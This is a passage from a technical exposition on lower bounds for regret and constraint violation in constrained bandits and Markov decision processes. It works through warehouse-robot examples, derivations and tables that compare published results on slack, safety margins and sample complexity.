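Each unit of permitted violation lowers the regret bound by about 5 when the slack is 0.1, and by about 50 when it is 0.01. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a policy can gain less than H/ζ in reward for each unit by which it exceeds the threshold, a limit of 10 when H = 1 and ζ = 0.1. The rate here is half that limit because the rewards of the routes differ by 1/2 instead of 1. An algorithm can trade regret against violation by changing the threshold it aims for, as Liu and colleagues do when they raise it for relaxed feasibility and lower it for strict feasibility.

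The derivation uses only the sum of the excesses, so it needs only a bound on signed violation, and the result also holds for positive violation and per-episode safety. This pair of problems therefore doesn't show that any of the three is harder to achieve than another. The robot loses about 624 in the quiet warehouse whether it takes 1,249 detours first and then only the short route, or spreads the same caution evenly and is safe in every episode.

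The words "with probability at least 1 − δ" matter because an algorithm that meets the budget only on average can avoid the high-probability bound. Suppose the robot makes a single random choice before its first delivery. With probability 0.00125 it takes the detour on all million deliveries, and otherwise it always takes the short route. In the busy warehouse, its signed violation is −100,000 if it takes the detour and 125 if it takes the short route, which averages to about zero. Yet in the quiet warehouse, its regret is zero with probability 99.875%. This particular robot gains nothing on average, since its expected regret is still about 624.

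### Budgets of 125 and more

At v = 125 the bound falls to zero, because a robot that always takes the short route in the busy warehouse exceeds the limit by exactly 125. The ordinary √K lower bound on regret still applies, as it does for every budget. For three routes and a million deliveries, it is √(3,000,000)/20, or about 87, by the result that Garivier and colleagues rederive.

The cut-off at 125 depends on the choice of ε, however. A larger ε means more violation to offset, in exchange for a lower probability in the conclusion. For a general ε, Pinsker's inequality gives

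regret ≥ (Kε − v)/(2(ε + ζ)) with probability at least 1 − δ − ε√(2K).

Setting ε to 1/(2√(2K)), about 0.00035, makes the probability 1/2 − δ. With ζ = 0.1, the lower bound on regret is about 1,762 at v = 0 and 1,139 at v = 125. So even with a violation budget of 125, the learner still incurs regret from being cautious.

For still larger budgets, Pinsker's inequality no longer gives a useful bound, but the bound from Chen and colleagues on the error of any guessing rule does. If ε = 2v/K, the relative entropy is at most 16v²/K. A high value of W can be treated as a guess that the warehouse is busy. This guess is wrong in the busy warehouse with probability at most δ, so if δ is below e^(−16v²/K)/4, it must be wrong in the quiet one with probability at least e^(−16v²/K)/4. When it is wrong there, regret is at least v/(2(ε + ζ)). With v = 250, this is about 1,244, with a probability of at least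 9%. With v = 1,000, the guaranteed probability is below one in ten million. A budget equal to any fixed multiple of √K still leaves a regret of order √K/ζ with some constant probability, provided δ is small enough, but that probability shrinks very fast as the multiple grows.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, proves a bound with the same kind of exponential in a related model, online convex optimisation. In each round of this model, the learner picks a point from a convex set, and the loss and the constraint are both convex functions of that point. In the hard pair of problems, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of x. It exceeds its limit by g(x − 1) in problem A and by gx in problem B, for some small g, and observes this amount with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The best feasible choice is x = 1 in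 A, while only x = 0 is feasible in B.

Let R be a bound on expected regret that holds on every problem in the class, and v a similar bound on expected violation. Aggarwal compares the average value of 1 − x in the two problems:

1. In A, its expectation is the expected regret divided by K, and so at most R/K.
2. In B, the violation is g times the sum of the x values. The expectation of the average is therefore at least 1 − v/(gK), which is 1/2 when g = 2v/K.
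3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the likelihood ratio of the two problems, shows that the expectation in B is at most e^(Kg²/(2σ²)) × √(R/K).

Combining these and squaring gives

R ≥ (K/4) × e^(−4v²/(σ²K))

for budgets up to K/2. Since g depends on v, there is no budget at which this bound drops to zero. The bound also holds if only the final signed total counts as violation.

For a million rounds and σ = 1/2, the standard deviation of a fair coin, the bound on regret is about 195,000 at v = 125, 4,600 at v = 500, and below 1 at v = 1,000. These numbers are much larger than those for the warehouse because problem B has no slack. A cautious learner can't offset its excess with an occasional detour, so it has to give up nearly all its reward. Aggarwal's bound therefore applies to algorithms that must also handle problems without slack. It does not replace the 1/ζ bound for a class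 with a fixed positive slack.

In Aggarwal's model, a violation of order √K forces regret proportional to K, while regret of order √K requires a violation of at least order √(K log K). An algorithm called LEDGER achieves the second pair of rates, so the logarithm is a real part of the trade-off in that model, although bounds written with Õ would hide it.

### How much the cautious action loses

The factor 1/ζ multiplies the reward the robot gives up by being cautious, which is 1/2 per delivery in the warehouse. If the short route earned only 0.05 more than the others, the same 1,248 deliveries by other routes would lose 62 in reward instead of 624, which is less than the ordinary lower bound of 87.

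Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, make this dependence explicit for constrained multi-armed bandits. Let Δ measure the difference in loss between the most cautious strategy and the best feasible one, and let ω measure how large the best strategy's own losses are. For algorithms that are safe in every round with high probability, they prove that the worst-case expected regret is at least of order

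Δ√K/ζ + √(ωK).

In their construction, two of the three actions have low losses, and the learner doesn't know which of them is better or whether both exceed the constraint threshold of 1/2 by ε = 1/(6√K). The third action is below the threshold by the full slack ζ but has a higher loss. As in the warehouse, the learner must play this action with probability at least ε/(ε + ζ) in case the other two are over the threshold, which leads to the first term. The second term comes from the search for the better of the two low-loss actions, as in an ordinary bandit.

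The learner in this setting knows the most cautious strategy and its expected cost from the start, so d = ζ. The first term still applies because the learner needs to find out how costly the attractive actions are. If the cautious strategy is nearly as good as the best one, Δ is small and the constraint adds little to regret.

Genalti and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret bound depends on Δ and ω in the same way, but with a factor of 1/ζ on both terms. They conjecture that the lower bound is tight and that a better algorithm or analysis would remove 1/ζ from the second term. In the worst case, when Δ is of order 1, the first term is of order √K/ζ in both bounds.

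### Which problems the bound covers

The warehouse pair has one state, one step and one constraint. The same bound holds for larger problems, because adding states the agent never reaches, or steps on which nothing happens, changes neither total regret nor total violation. However, the bound does not grow with S, A or H.

Zuo and Stradi state their theorem for slack ζ up to 1/8. The argument for the pair of problems used here works for any ζ up to 1/2, because it requires only that the detour's cost, 1/2 − ζ, is not negative. For the 1/(dζ) term, they use a second pair in which one action costs 1/2 + 2ζ, and the stricter limit keeps the costs in that pair valid.

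The threshold of 1/2 also makes the problem especially hard, because a cost that is either 0 or 1 has the highest variance when its mean is 1/2. If the threshold were 0.01, each trip along the short route would give about 25 times as much information about a given ε, and ε would have to be about five times smaller to keep the total relative entropy at 1/16. With a slack of 0.01 and a million deliveries, the bound would be about 1,240 instead of 6,173. For the same slack, a constraint on rare events can therefore require less regret than one on frequent events.

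The robot is uncertain about costs, whereas Liu and colleagues treat the cost function as known and only the transitions as unknown. Adding a second step extends the argument to their setting. The chosen route now leads to a "blocked" state with probability equal to its former expected cost, and to a "free" state otherwise. The learner knows that every action costs 1 in the blocked state and 0 in the free state, but it must learn the probability that the short route leads to the blocked state, which is 1/2 in one warehouse and 1/2 + ε in the other. The slack, the relative entropy and the regret are unchanged, so the √K/ζ bound holds with three states and two steps even when the learner knows every reward and cost.

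## The cost of starting from a barely safe policy

The √K/ζ bound doesn't depend on the safety margin of the learner's baseline policy. A narrow margin adds regret separately when the learner has to be safe in every episode, because it can then explore only as much as the margin allows. With no margin, it can't explore, and its regret grows in proportion to K.

### A baseline exactly at the limit

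*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proved this for decision trees in which an agent's choices alternate with random events, as in a game against an unknown opponent. In general, any algorithm that stays within the cost threshold in every round with high probability has regret of order K. In their slides on the paper, Bernasconi and colleagues say the difficulty arises when the feasible strategy the learner knows has a cost exactly at the threshold.

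An example with two warehouses, adapted from a later construction by Zuo and Stradi, shows why. The robot knows the usual route, its baseline, and has two new routes to try. The expected cost of a delivery must not exceed 1/2.

| | Usual route | North route | South route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost if north is safe | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − ζ | 1/2 + 2ζ |
| Expected cost if south is safe | 1/2 − d | 1/2 + 2ζ | 1/2 − ζ |

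In either warehouse the robot should always take whichever new route is safe. The slack is ζ in both.

Suppose d = 0. If a policy takes the new routes with total probability p, its expected costs in the two warehouses add up to 1 + ζp. This sum exceeds twice the threshold whenever p > 0, so every policy that tries a new route is unsafe in at least one warehouse.

Suppose north is the safe route, and consider the first policy with which the robot tries anything new. Until then it has seen only the usual route, which looks the same in both warehouses, so it picks this policy with the same probability in both. It picks a policy that is unsafe here with probability at most δ. It also picks one that is unsafe in the other warehouse with probability at most δ, because that choice would be a violation there. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the robot therefore takes the usual route on all K deliveries,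 and its regret is then K.

A learner that knows no safe policy is worse off. Without the usual route, any mixture of north and south has an average cost of 1/2 + ζ/2 across the two warehouses. Any choice for the first delivery is unsafe in at least one warehouse, so in one of them the robot breaks the limit on that delivery with probability at least 1/2.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a more general condition under which no algorithm that is safe in every round can have sublinear regret. Its example with finitely many actions assumes that any two candidate constraint functions differ by at least a fixed amount on some action in an initial set. The warehouses don't satisfy this assumption, because the usual route has the same cost in both.

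A positive margin lets the robot explore by mixing new routes with its baseline, but only because the constraint applies to a policy's expected cost. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) point out in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that if every action had to be safe, a multi-armed bandit would be unsolvable even with a known safe action, because taking that action reveals nothing about the others.

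### The 1/d² bound for bandits

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on the margin. Let r be the baseline's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any algorithm whose policies are all feasible, some bandit problem has an expected regret of at least

(1 − r)/(21d²),

provided K is at least 8e/d², or about 22/d². (If the ordinary √(AK) bound is larger, that bound applies instead.) The factor 1 − r appears because a learner confined to a nearly optimal baseline loses little.

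The proof uses two problems that differ in the cost of one uncertain action. With r = 0.3, they are as follows:

| Action | Reward | Cost in problem one | Cost in problem two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | b − d | b − d |
| Risky | 1 | b + 2d | b + 2d |
| Filler | 0.2 | b − d | b − d |
| Uncertain | 0.6 | b + 2d | b − d |

In problem one, the best policy plays the baseline with probability 2/3 and the risky action with probability 1/3, for an average reward of 0.53. The uncertain action doesn't help there, because the risky action has a higher reward at the same cost. In problem two, the best policy replaces the baseline entirely with the uncertain action, which raises the average reward to 0.73.

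A learner with low regret in both problems must therefore play the baseline more than half the time in problem one and less than half the time in problem two. To tell the problems apart, it must try the uncertain action, the only one that differs between them. The observed costs of that action have Gaussian noise of variance 1 and means that differ by 3d, so each trial adds 9d²/2 to the relative entropy. The relative entropy must reach at least 1/2, which takes at least 1/(9d²) trials. In problem one each trial loses 0.4, or 4(1 − r)/7 in general, so the regret is at least 4(1 − r)/(63d²).

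This is slightly more than the theorem states. The published proof contains two errors. Its value for the relative entropy of a trial, 2d², is too small, and the policy it treats as best in problem two uses only the uncertain action, although mixing in the risky action is better. The stated bound still holds after both errors are corrected, because the proof also underestimates the loss from each trial.

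No action in either problem has a cost below b − d, so the baseline is as cautious as possible and d = ζ, as Zuo and Stradi observe. The √K/ζ bound is then at least as strong as the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues. At K = 22/d², the smallest number of rounds the theorem allows, √K/(32d) is about 0.15/d², three times their bound for a baseline with no reward. The gap widens as K increases because their bound does not grow with K.

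For learners with a strictly safe strategy, the slides by Bernasconi and colleagues give a tight rate of √K/d, where d is that strategy's margin. This rate is also a worst case over a set of problems, some of which have d = ζ. Neither result shows how much a learner loses when its baseline is barely safe but much safer policies exist.

### When much safer policies exist

Zuo and Stradi answer this with the north and south routes, now with a positive margin d of at most ζ/4. If a policy takes the new routes with total probability p, its expected costs in the two warehouses add up to

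1 − 2d + (ζ + 2d)p.

A policy that is safe in both warehouses must keep this sum at or below 1, so

p ≤ 2d/(ζ + 2d),

which is less than 2d/ζ. The robot can learn which warehouse it is in only from trips on the new routes. Their costs differ by 3ζ between the warehouses, and each trip adds at most 48ζ² to the relative entropy. While its policies are safe in both warehouses, the robot therefore gains at most 96dζ per delivery.

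Telling the warehouses apart takes about 1/ζ² trips on the new routes, and the robot can take such a trip on only a fraction d/ζ of its deliveries. It therefore needs about 1/(dζ) deliveries. On most of them it takes the usual route and loses a reward of 1 each time, so the bound is of order 1/(dζ).

A rigorous proof has to account for the robot leaving the common safe set early, since a single delivery outside it could be much more informative. Zuo and Stradi therefore compare only the first n deliveries, where n is 1/(768dζ) rounded up, and if the robot selects a policy that is unsafe in at least one warehouse, they stop recording before it makes that delivery. The relative entropy of this record between the warehouses is below 1/8, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event in it differs by at most 1/4 between them.

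Suppose again that north is safe. The robot might leave the common safe set in two ways:

- It selects a policy that is unsafe in its own warehouse. A safe algorithm does this with probability at most δ.
- It selects a policy that would be unsafe if south were the safe route, such as always going north. In the other warehouse this has probability at most δ, so here it has probability at most δ + 1/4.

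With probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, the robot does neither during the first n deliveries. Since d is at most ζ/4, p is at most 1/3, and the robot loses at least 2/3 per delivery on average. Its regret is then at least 2n/3, which gives

regret ≥ 1/(1152dζ).

Always going north would have been both safe and optimal, but the robot could not know this. As d shrinks, the waiting time grows. Once it exceeds K, regret is linear again, as it is for a baseline with no margin.

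If the usual route earned only g less than the new ones, instead of 1 less, the bound would be g/(1152dζ). The factor 1 − r scales the bandit bound in the same way.

### A margin of 0.01 and a slack of 0.1

With d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the robot can take the new routes on at most one delivery in six. It can reach this rate only by going north and south with probability 1/12 each, which puts its expected cost exactly at the limit in both warehouses. A trip north blocks a crew with probability 0.4 in one warehouse and 0.7 in the other. Each trip on a new route therefore adds at most 0.192 to the relative entropy, and each delivery adds at most 0.032 on average.

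Although 1/(dζ) is 1,000 here, the theorem's constant is so small that the guaranteed regret is only 0.87. Another inequality from Pacchiano and colleagues' proof gives a more informative bound. If an event has probability at least 1/2 in one problem and at most δ in the other, the relative entropy is at least ½ ln(1/(4δ)). For δ = 0.01 this is 1.61, and the robot can't accumulate that much relative entropy in 50 deliveries. Therefore, with probability at least 0.49, it stays within the common safe set for 51 deliveries and loses at least 42 in reward.

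The same calculation for smaller margins, with ζ and δ unchanged, gives the following:

| Margin d | Largest share of trips on new routes | Deliveries near the baseline | Regret | Values of K for which 1/(dζ) exceeds √K/ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7% | 51 | 42 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 428 | 420 | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 4,199 | 4,191 | 100,000 to 100,000,000 |

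The last column compares only orders of magnitude. The term 1/(dζ) exceeds √K/ζ when K is below 1/d², and Zuo and Stradi's theorem applies once K is at least 1/(dζ). Between these values, the margin determines the regret. Above 1/d², the √K/ζ term is larger because the regret due to a small margin does not grow with K. When d = ζ, the two ends of the range coincide, which is why Pacchiano and colleagues' construction could not separate the two effects.

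Constants matter when the margin is as large as 0.01. At K = 1,000, the busy and quiet warehouses of the previous section force a regret of about 50, also with probability 0.49, so the two effects are about equal from the start. For d = 0.001 and K = 10,000, the same two warehouses force a regret of about 171, well below the 420 in the table.

For their full theorem, Zuo and Stradi choose whichever pair of warehouses is harder for the given K. The larger of two terms is at least half their sum, so some problem forces a regret of order

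√K/ζ + 1/(dζ),

which their algorithm MA-OPS matches.

The robot in these examples knows its baseline's cost exactly. If it knew only that the usual route was safe, it could take that route repeatedly until it had a reliable estimate of the margin. Pacchiano and colleagues analyse this approach for bandits and find that the extra regret is of order (1 − r)/d², up to a logarithm, unless the baseline is nearly optimal. When d is much smaller than ζ, measuring the margin can take longer than searching for a better baseline.

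### If the learner may break the limit early on

The 1/(dζ) bound does not apply to a learner that is allowed to violate the constraint at the start. The robot stays near its baseline only because every faster way to learn is unsafe in one of the warehouses.

Suppose the robot instead takes the north route on each of its first 103 deliveries. If it blocks a crew on fewer than 55% of these deliveries, it continues north. Otherwise, it switches to south for good. With ζ = 0.1, the probability that it makes the wrong choice is below 1% by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value.

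Both new routes earn the full reward, so this robot has no regret. If north is the unsafe route, the trial exceeds the limit by 0.2 per delivery, or about 21 in total, regardless of d. In general, the trial takes about 1/ζ² deliveries and exceeds the limit by 2ζ on each, so the total violation is of order 1/ζ. With a margin of 0.0001, the robot can therefore avoid a regret of more than 4,000 by accepting a violation of 21. If only signed violation counts, 206 later trips south offset the whole excess, because each is 0.1 below the limit.

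CV-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, applies the same idea to general CMDPs. It starts without a known safe policy and finds one in a number of episodes that does not grow with K, so its total positive violation does not grow with K either. The √K/ζ bound still applies to it. In the tree model of Bernasconi and colleagues, a learner allowed a larger total violation, of order √K, can also keep its regret to order √K, whatever the margin of the strategy it knows.

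## Lower bounds that include states, actions and horizon

The √K/ζ bound comes from problems with a single state, so it doesn't grow with S, A or H. The tree problems force a regret that grows with all three, but that regret doesn't depend on the slack. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved a bound that contains all four quantities. It concerns a learner that has a simulator and only has to return one good policy at the end. If that policy must meet the constraint and earn within η of the best feasible reward, the learner needs at least of order

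SA ln(1/δ)/((1 − γ)⁵η²ζ²)

samples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure and γ is a discount factor. (The paper writes ε for η.) An unconstrained problem needs only about SA/((1 − γ)³η²) samples, up to logarithms.

### Learning from a simulator

A discounted problem runs forever instead of in episodes, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. The expected total is the same as that of an undiscounted process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. Such a process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99, and this average corresponds to the horizon H of an episodic problem.

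A simulator, or generative model, lets the learner choose any state and action and receive a randomly drawn next state, which counts as one sample. The learner can study a state without travelling to it and simulate a dangerous action without causing harm. Unlike the robot that had to stay near its baseline, it doesn't need to be cautious while learning, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring the final policy to meet the constraint.

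### Why the cost has to be known so accurately

Vaswani and colleagues explain the bound with a two-action example. They state the constraint as a minimum instead of a maximum, which only reverses the sign. The first action gives a reward of H but falls short of the requirement by ζ. The second gives no reward but exceeds the requirement by ζ. The best policy plays each action half the time and gets a reward of H/2.

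Suppose the learner underestimates the second action's surplus by a small amount e. To meet the requirement according to its own estimates, it plays the second action with probability ζ/(2ζ − e), which is about 1/2 + e/(4ζ). It then loses about He/(4ζ) in reward. To keep this loss below η, the learner must know the surplus to within order ηζ/H. In an unconstrained problem, it would only need to know each action's value to within order η.

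### Deliveries and shelf checks

The full construction hides this small difference among many states and actions. Suppose the warehouse robot now works in an aisle, where it makes one delivery and checks one shelf per step until it breaks down. It can instead go to the depot, where it never breaks down but makes no deliveries and checks 0.52 shelves per step. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average, so a run in the depot averages 52 checks. The operator requires an average of at least 51 checks per run, so the slack is 1.

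In an ordinary aisle, the robot breaks down with probability 1.0101% per step. It works for 50 steps on average before it breaks down or the run ends, so it averages 50 deliveries and 50 checks, which is one check too few. The robot therefore has to spend half its runs in the depot, and it averages 25 deliveries.

There are S ordinary aisles, with A driving styles in each. Every combination of ordinary aisle and driving style has a breakdown probability of 1.0101%, except possibly one, which has 1.0061%. There is also a default aisle with a single driving style, and its breakdown probability lies between these two.

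| Where the robot works | Deliveries and checks in such a run | Largest share of runs there | Average deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combination | 50 | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Default aisle | 50.05 | 51.3% | 25.7 |
| Special combination | 50.1 | 52.6% | 26.4 |

The special combination averages nearly 1.4 more deliveries than an ordinary one. Only 0.05 of these come from the longer working time, and the rest come from the runs that the robot no longer has to spend in the depot.

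Suppose the learner must, with probability 99%, return a policy within η = 0.3 deliveries of the best one. If no combination is special, any policy that close to the best uses a given ordinary combination on at most 22.5% of runs. If that combination is special, any policy that close to the best uses it on at least 30.1% of runs. No policy is within 0.3 deliveries of the best in both cases, so the learner has to check each of the SA combinations.

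One simulated step adds about 8 × 10⁻⁸ to the relative entropy between the two cases. The total must reach 1.61 for δ = 0.01, by the inequality used earlier for learners with a small margin, so the learner needs about 20 million samples of each combination. If the operator dropped the required checks, the learner could ignore a difference of 0.1 deliveries. A hard problem with the same η would then need a difference of about 1.2, and the same calculation gives about 140,000 samples per combination.

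The extra samples are also unnecessary if the returned policy may miss the requirement by η. A robot that needs only 50.7 checks can spend 65% of its runs in an ordinary aisle and average 32.5 deliveries, which is more than any policy achieves with 51 checks. For this relaxed problem, Vaswani and colleagues give an algorithm that, whatever the slack, needs no more samples than an unconstrained problem does, up to logarithmic factors.

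In the construction, a binary tree with S + 1 branches leads to the aisles, and at the end of its branch the robot chooses between the aisle and the depot. An ordinary aisle falls short of the requirement by a constant multiple of ζ, and the special combination reduces this shortfall by an amount of order ηζ/H.

One step of the published proof needs a small correction. It assumes that if no combination is special, a valid policy must use the default aisle almost as often as the best policy does. But a policy can move a small share of its runs to ordinary aisles and still be within η of the best. Looking instead at how often the policy uses the combination in question, as in the example above, fixes the proof and changes only the constants.

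### Where H⁵ and 1/ζ² come from

Let p be the probability that the robot keeps working after a step. Its expected working time is 1/(1 − γp), which is of order H. The number of samples per combination then follows in four steps:

1. The learner has to know the expected working time to an accuracy of order ηζ/H.
2. A small change in p changes the working time by about H² times as much. The learner therefore has to know p to an accuracy of order ηζ/H³.
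3. Breakdowns are rare, with a probability of order 1/H per step, so the variance of a single sample is also of order 1/H.
4. The number of samples required is the variance divided by the square of the accuracy, which is (1/H) × H⁶/(η²ζ²) = H⁵/(η²ζ²).

Without the constraint, the accuracy in the first step would be η, and the result would be H³/η². The constraint therefore multiplies the number of samples by H²/ζ², and this entire factor comes from the first step.

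They also depend on the units. If we write z = ζ/H for the slack as a fraction of the largest possible total cost, the extra factor is 1/z². Ignoring constants, a problem whose slack is a tenth of the maximum needs about 100 times as many samples as an unconstrained one, whether its horizon is 10 or 1,000.

Bounds in different units are easy to misread. Vaswani and colleagues discuss an earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues, whose sample bound has only (1 − γ)² in the denominator because it is stated with rewards and slack as fractions of their maximum. In the units used here, the denominator has (1 − γ)⁶, so the bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of H.

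Vaswani and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It tightens the constraint by an amount of order ηζ/H so that estimation errors don't make the final policy infeasible. The algorithm takes the slack ζ as an input, but a learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about SAH³/ζ² extra samples. Since η is at most H, this is never more than the main term.

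### From sample counts to regret

A lower bound on the number of episodes a learner needs to find a good policy implies a lower bound on regret. Suppose that after K episodes, a learner has regret at most R and signed violation at most zero on every problem in a class. A mixture policy can then pick one of the learner's K policies at random and follow it for a whole episode. Its expected cost is the average cost of the K policies, which is at most b, and its expected reward is within R/K of the best feasible policy's. The learner has therefore found a feasible policy with accuracy η = R/K in K episodes.

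If every method needs at least M/η² episodes for accuracy η, then

K ≥ M/(R/K)² = MK²/R²,

and so R ≥ √(MK). With M = SAH⁵/ζ², this gives

regret ≥ √(SAH⁵K)/ζ,

up to a constant. It equals the unconstrained bound √(SAH³K) divided by the relative slack ζ/H.

The argument needs only signed violation, so its conclusion also holds for the two stricter measures.

A small violation budget makes little difference. If the signed violation is v instead of zero, the mixture exceeds the threshold by v/K. Playing the most cautious policy with probability about v/(Kζ) corrects this and loses at most about Hv/(Kζ) in reward. This loss is at most η if v is at most ηζK/H, which equals √(SAH³K) when η = √(SAH⁵/K)/ζ.

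### Samples are not episodes

Liu and colleagues use M = SAH⁵/ζ² to compare their algorithm with a lower bound. They state in one sentence that the discounted bound "translates to" SAH⁵/(η²ζ²) for episodic CMDPs. They then argue that a learner without a simulator can't do better, because a learner with one could generate the same episodes.

That argument is sound, but each episode takes H samples to generate, and Liu and colleagues don't count them. If a learner succeeds after K episodes, a simulator can reproduce its data with KH samples. The discounted bound requires KH to be at least of order SAH⁵/(η²ζ²), and therefore

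K ≥ SAH⁴/(η²ζ²),

up to constants and logarithms. The corresponding regret is √(SAH⁴K)/ζ, which is smaller than the earlier figure by a factor of √H. For a horizon of 100, this is a factor of 10.

The factor is missing because the discounted problem has the same transition probabilities at every step, whereas Liu and colleagues let them differ from step to step. Their learner therefore has to estimate H times as many distributions from the same number of episodes. The unconstrained bounds differ in the same way, with √(SAH²K) when transitions are fixed and √(SAH³K) when they may vary.

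Liu and colleagues' claim could still be true, but proving it would require hard problems whose transitions vary by step. Their appendices prove only their upper bound. Zuo and Stradi's later lower bound applies to episodic problems but has no factor of S, A or H, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) treats problems without episodes. No published proof of the episodic bound seems to exist.

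### A proof for episodes

The tree problems of Domingues and colleagues provide a lower bound that includes states, actions and horizon. The derivation below starts from the version with costs and no slack, in which every learner has a violation of order √(SAH³K). It then adds a cautious option that lets the learner avoid the violation by giving up reward.

As before, one of N combinations lowers the chance of the bad state by ε, the bad state costs 1 in each of the last G steps, and the threshold is b = G(1/2 − ε). Three changes are necessary:

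- A new starting state lets the agent enter the tree or go to a depot for the rest of the episode.
- The depot has a total cost of b − ζ and no reward.
- An agent that enters the tree earns 1 in each of the last G steps, in the good state and the bad state alike.

The slack is now ζ in every problem, because the depot has the lowest cost. The best feasible policy always uses the good combination and earns G. A policy that goes to the depot with probability w loses Gw, and its reward depends on nothing else. If it uses the good combination with probability x, its expected cost exceeds the threshold by

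Gε(1 − x − w) − ζw.

Let D be the expected number of episodes in the depot, and nᵢ the number in which the learner uses the good combination i. Adding up the excess over all K episodes gives an expected signed violation of

Gε(K − Eᵢ[nᵢ]) − (Gε + ζ)D.

The first term is the violation from the version without slack. Let F be the lower bound on its average over the N problems. The proof of that bound still applies, because the depot is the same in every problem and a visit there reveals nothing about the good combination. If the learner keeps its expected signed violation at or below v on every problem, then on at least one of them

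regret = GD ≥ G(F − v)/(Gε + ζ).

In the earlier example with 32 combinations, 3,200 episodes and G = 5, F is about 265 and Gε is about 0.17. With v = 0, the regret is at least 611 for a slack of 2, 1,133 for a slack of 1, and 1,977 for a slack of 0.5. The unconstrained bound for the same tree is 265.

In general, G is of order H and F is of order √(SAH³K). Provided that ζ is at least Gε and v is at most F/2, the regret is therefore at least of order

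H × √(SAH³K)/ζ = √(SAH⁵K)/ζ.

This argument proves the episodic bound for transitions that may differ by step. Without the waiting state, the number of combinations drops from order HSA to order SA, and the bound becomes √(SAH⁴K)/ζ, which the simulator argument also gives.

The tree also gives the number of episodes that Liu and colleagues state. After too few episodes, the learner can't identify the good combination, so the policy it returns must go to the depot with probability about Gε/ζ, which reduces its reward by about G²ε/ζ. To reduce this loss to η, the learner has to detect an ε of order ηζ/H², which takes about N/ε² episodes. With N of order HSA, that is about SAH⁵/(η²ζ²) episodes.

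| | Same transitions at every step | Transitions may differ by step |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes for accuracy η, no constraint | SAH²/η² | SAH³/η² |
| Episodes for accuracy η, constraint met exactly | SAH⁴/(η²ζ²) | SAH⁵/(η²ζ²) |
| Regret, no constraint | √(SAH²K) | √(SAH³K) |
| Regret, signed violation at most zero | √(SAH⁴K)/ζ | √(SAH⁵K)/ζ |

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues finds a feasible policy in SAH⁵/(η²ζ²) episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds for that task therefore match in S, A, H, η and ζ when transitions depend on the step.

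### What the learner may know, and how much it may violate

The bound holds even if the learner in the tree problems already knows every reward and cost, as well as the depot and its exact cost. Knowing the depot gives the learner a baseline with d = ζ, so a better baseline can't remove the bound. If the baseline is barely safe and the learner has to be safe in every episode, the separate 1/(dζ) term also applies.

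Each unit of permitted violation lowers the regret bound by G/(Gε + ζ), which is of order H/ζ when the slack is large enough. No policy can gain reward faster than H/ζ per unit of violation, so the tree problems match the maximum rate up to a constant factor. In the example with a slack of 1, each unit of violation lowers the bound by about 4.3.

The bound reaches zero at v = F, which is of order √(SAH³K). For v ≥ F, only the unconstrained regret bound remains. This agrees with the result for relaxed feasibility. A violation of √(SAH³K) over K episodes averages √(SAH³/K) per episode. This average equals η when K = SAH³/η², the number of episodes that an unconstrained problem requires.

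The derivation assumes a limit on expected violation, but it also covers learners that are safe only with high probability, because no policy in these problems exceeds the threshold by more than Gε. In the example, a learner that is safe throughout the run with probability 99% has an expected signed violation of at most 0.01 × 3,200 × 0.17, or about 5.5. With a slack of 1, allowing for this violation lowers the regret bound from 1,133 to about 1,110.

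### Ranges of slack and accuracy

The theorem of Vaswani and colleagues holds for all sufficiently small η and δ, and for discount factors close enough to 1 that the horizon is longer than log S. The horizon condition keeps the walk through the binary tree from using up most of the discounted reward. They show that suitable limits on η and δ exist but don't calculate them. The limit on η can be at most H × min(1, γH/ζ).

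The lower bound is stated without a range for ζ, but the construction implies one. The depot has to provide b + ζ from checks worth at most 1 per step, so b + ζ can't be much more than H. The requirement b also has to be at least as large as an ordinary aisle's shortfall, which is proportional to ζ. The slack ζ can therefore be any positive number up to a constant fraction of H. At the top of this range, the factor H²/ζ² is a constant, and the constrained problem is no harder than the unconstrained one, up to constant factors.

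In the tree problems, the slack can't exceed the threshold, because the depot's cost would otherwise be negative. Since G is at least H/3 and ε is at most 1/4, every slack up to H/12 is possible. The proof requires at least HSA episodes, as in the unconstrained proof, and a horizon long enough for the agent to reach every leaf.

The condition ζ ≥ Gε requires K to be at least of order SAH³/ζ². With fewer episodes, a learner that keeps its violation low loses a constant fraction of the maximum reward, so its regret is of order HK. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 12 and a slack of 0.5, SAH³/ζ² is about 138,000 episodes. However, the constants in the proof are much smaller than 1, and in the 32-combination example Gε falls below 0.5 after fewer than 400 episodes.

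Adding constraints doesn't weaken the bound, since they could all be copies of the first. With several constraints, the slack needs a new definition, because the policy with the largest margin on one constraint may have little or no margin on another. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes each policy's smallest margin across the constraints, and defines the slack as the largest of these over all policies.

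## Algorithms when violations in some episodes may be offset by others

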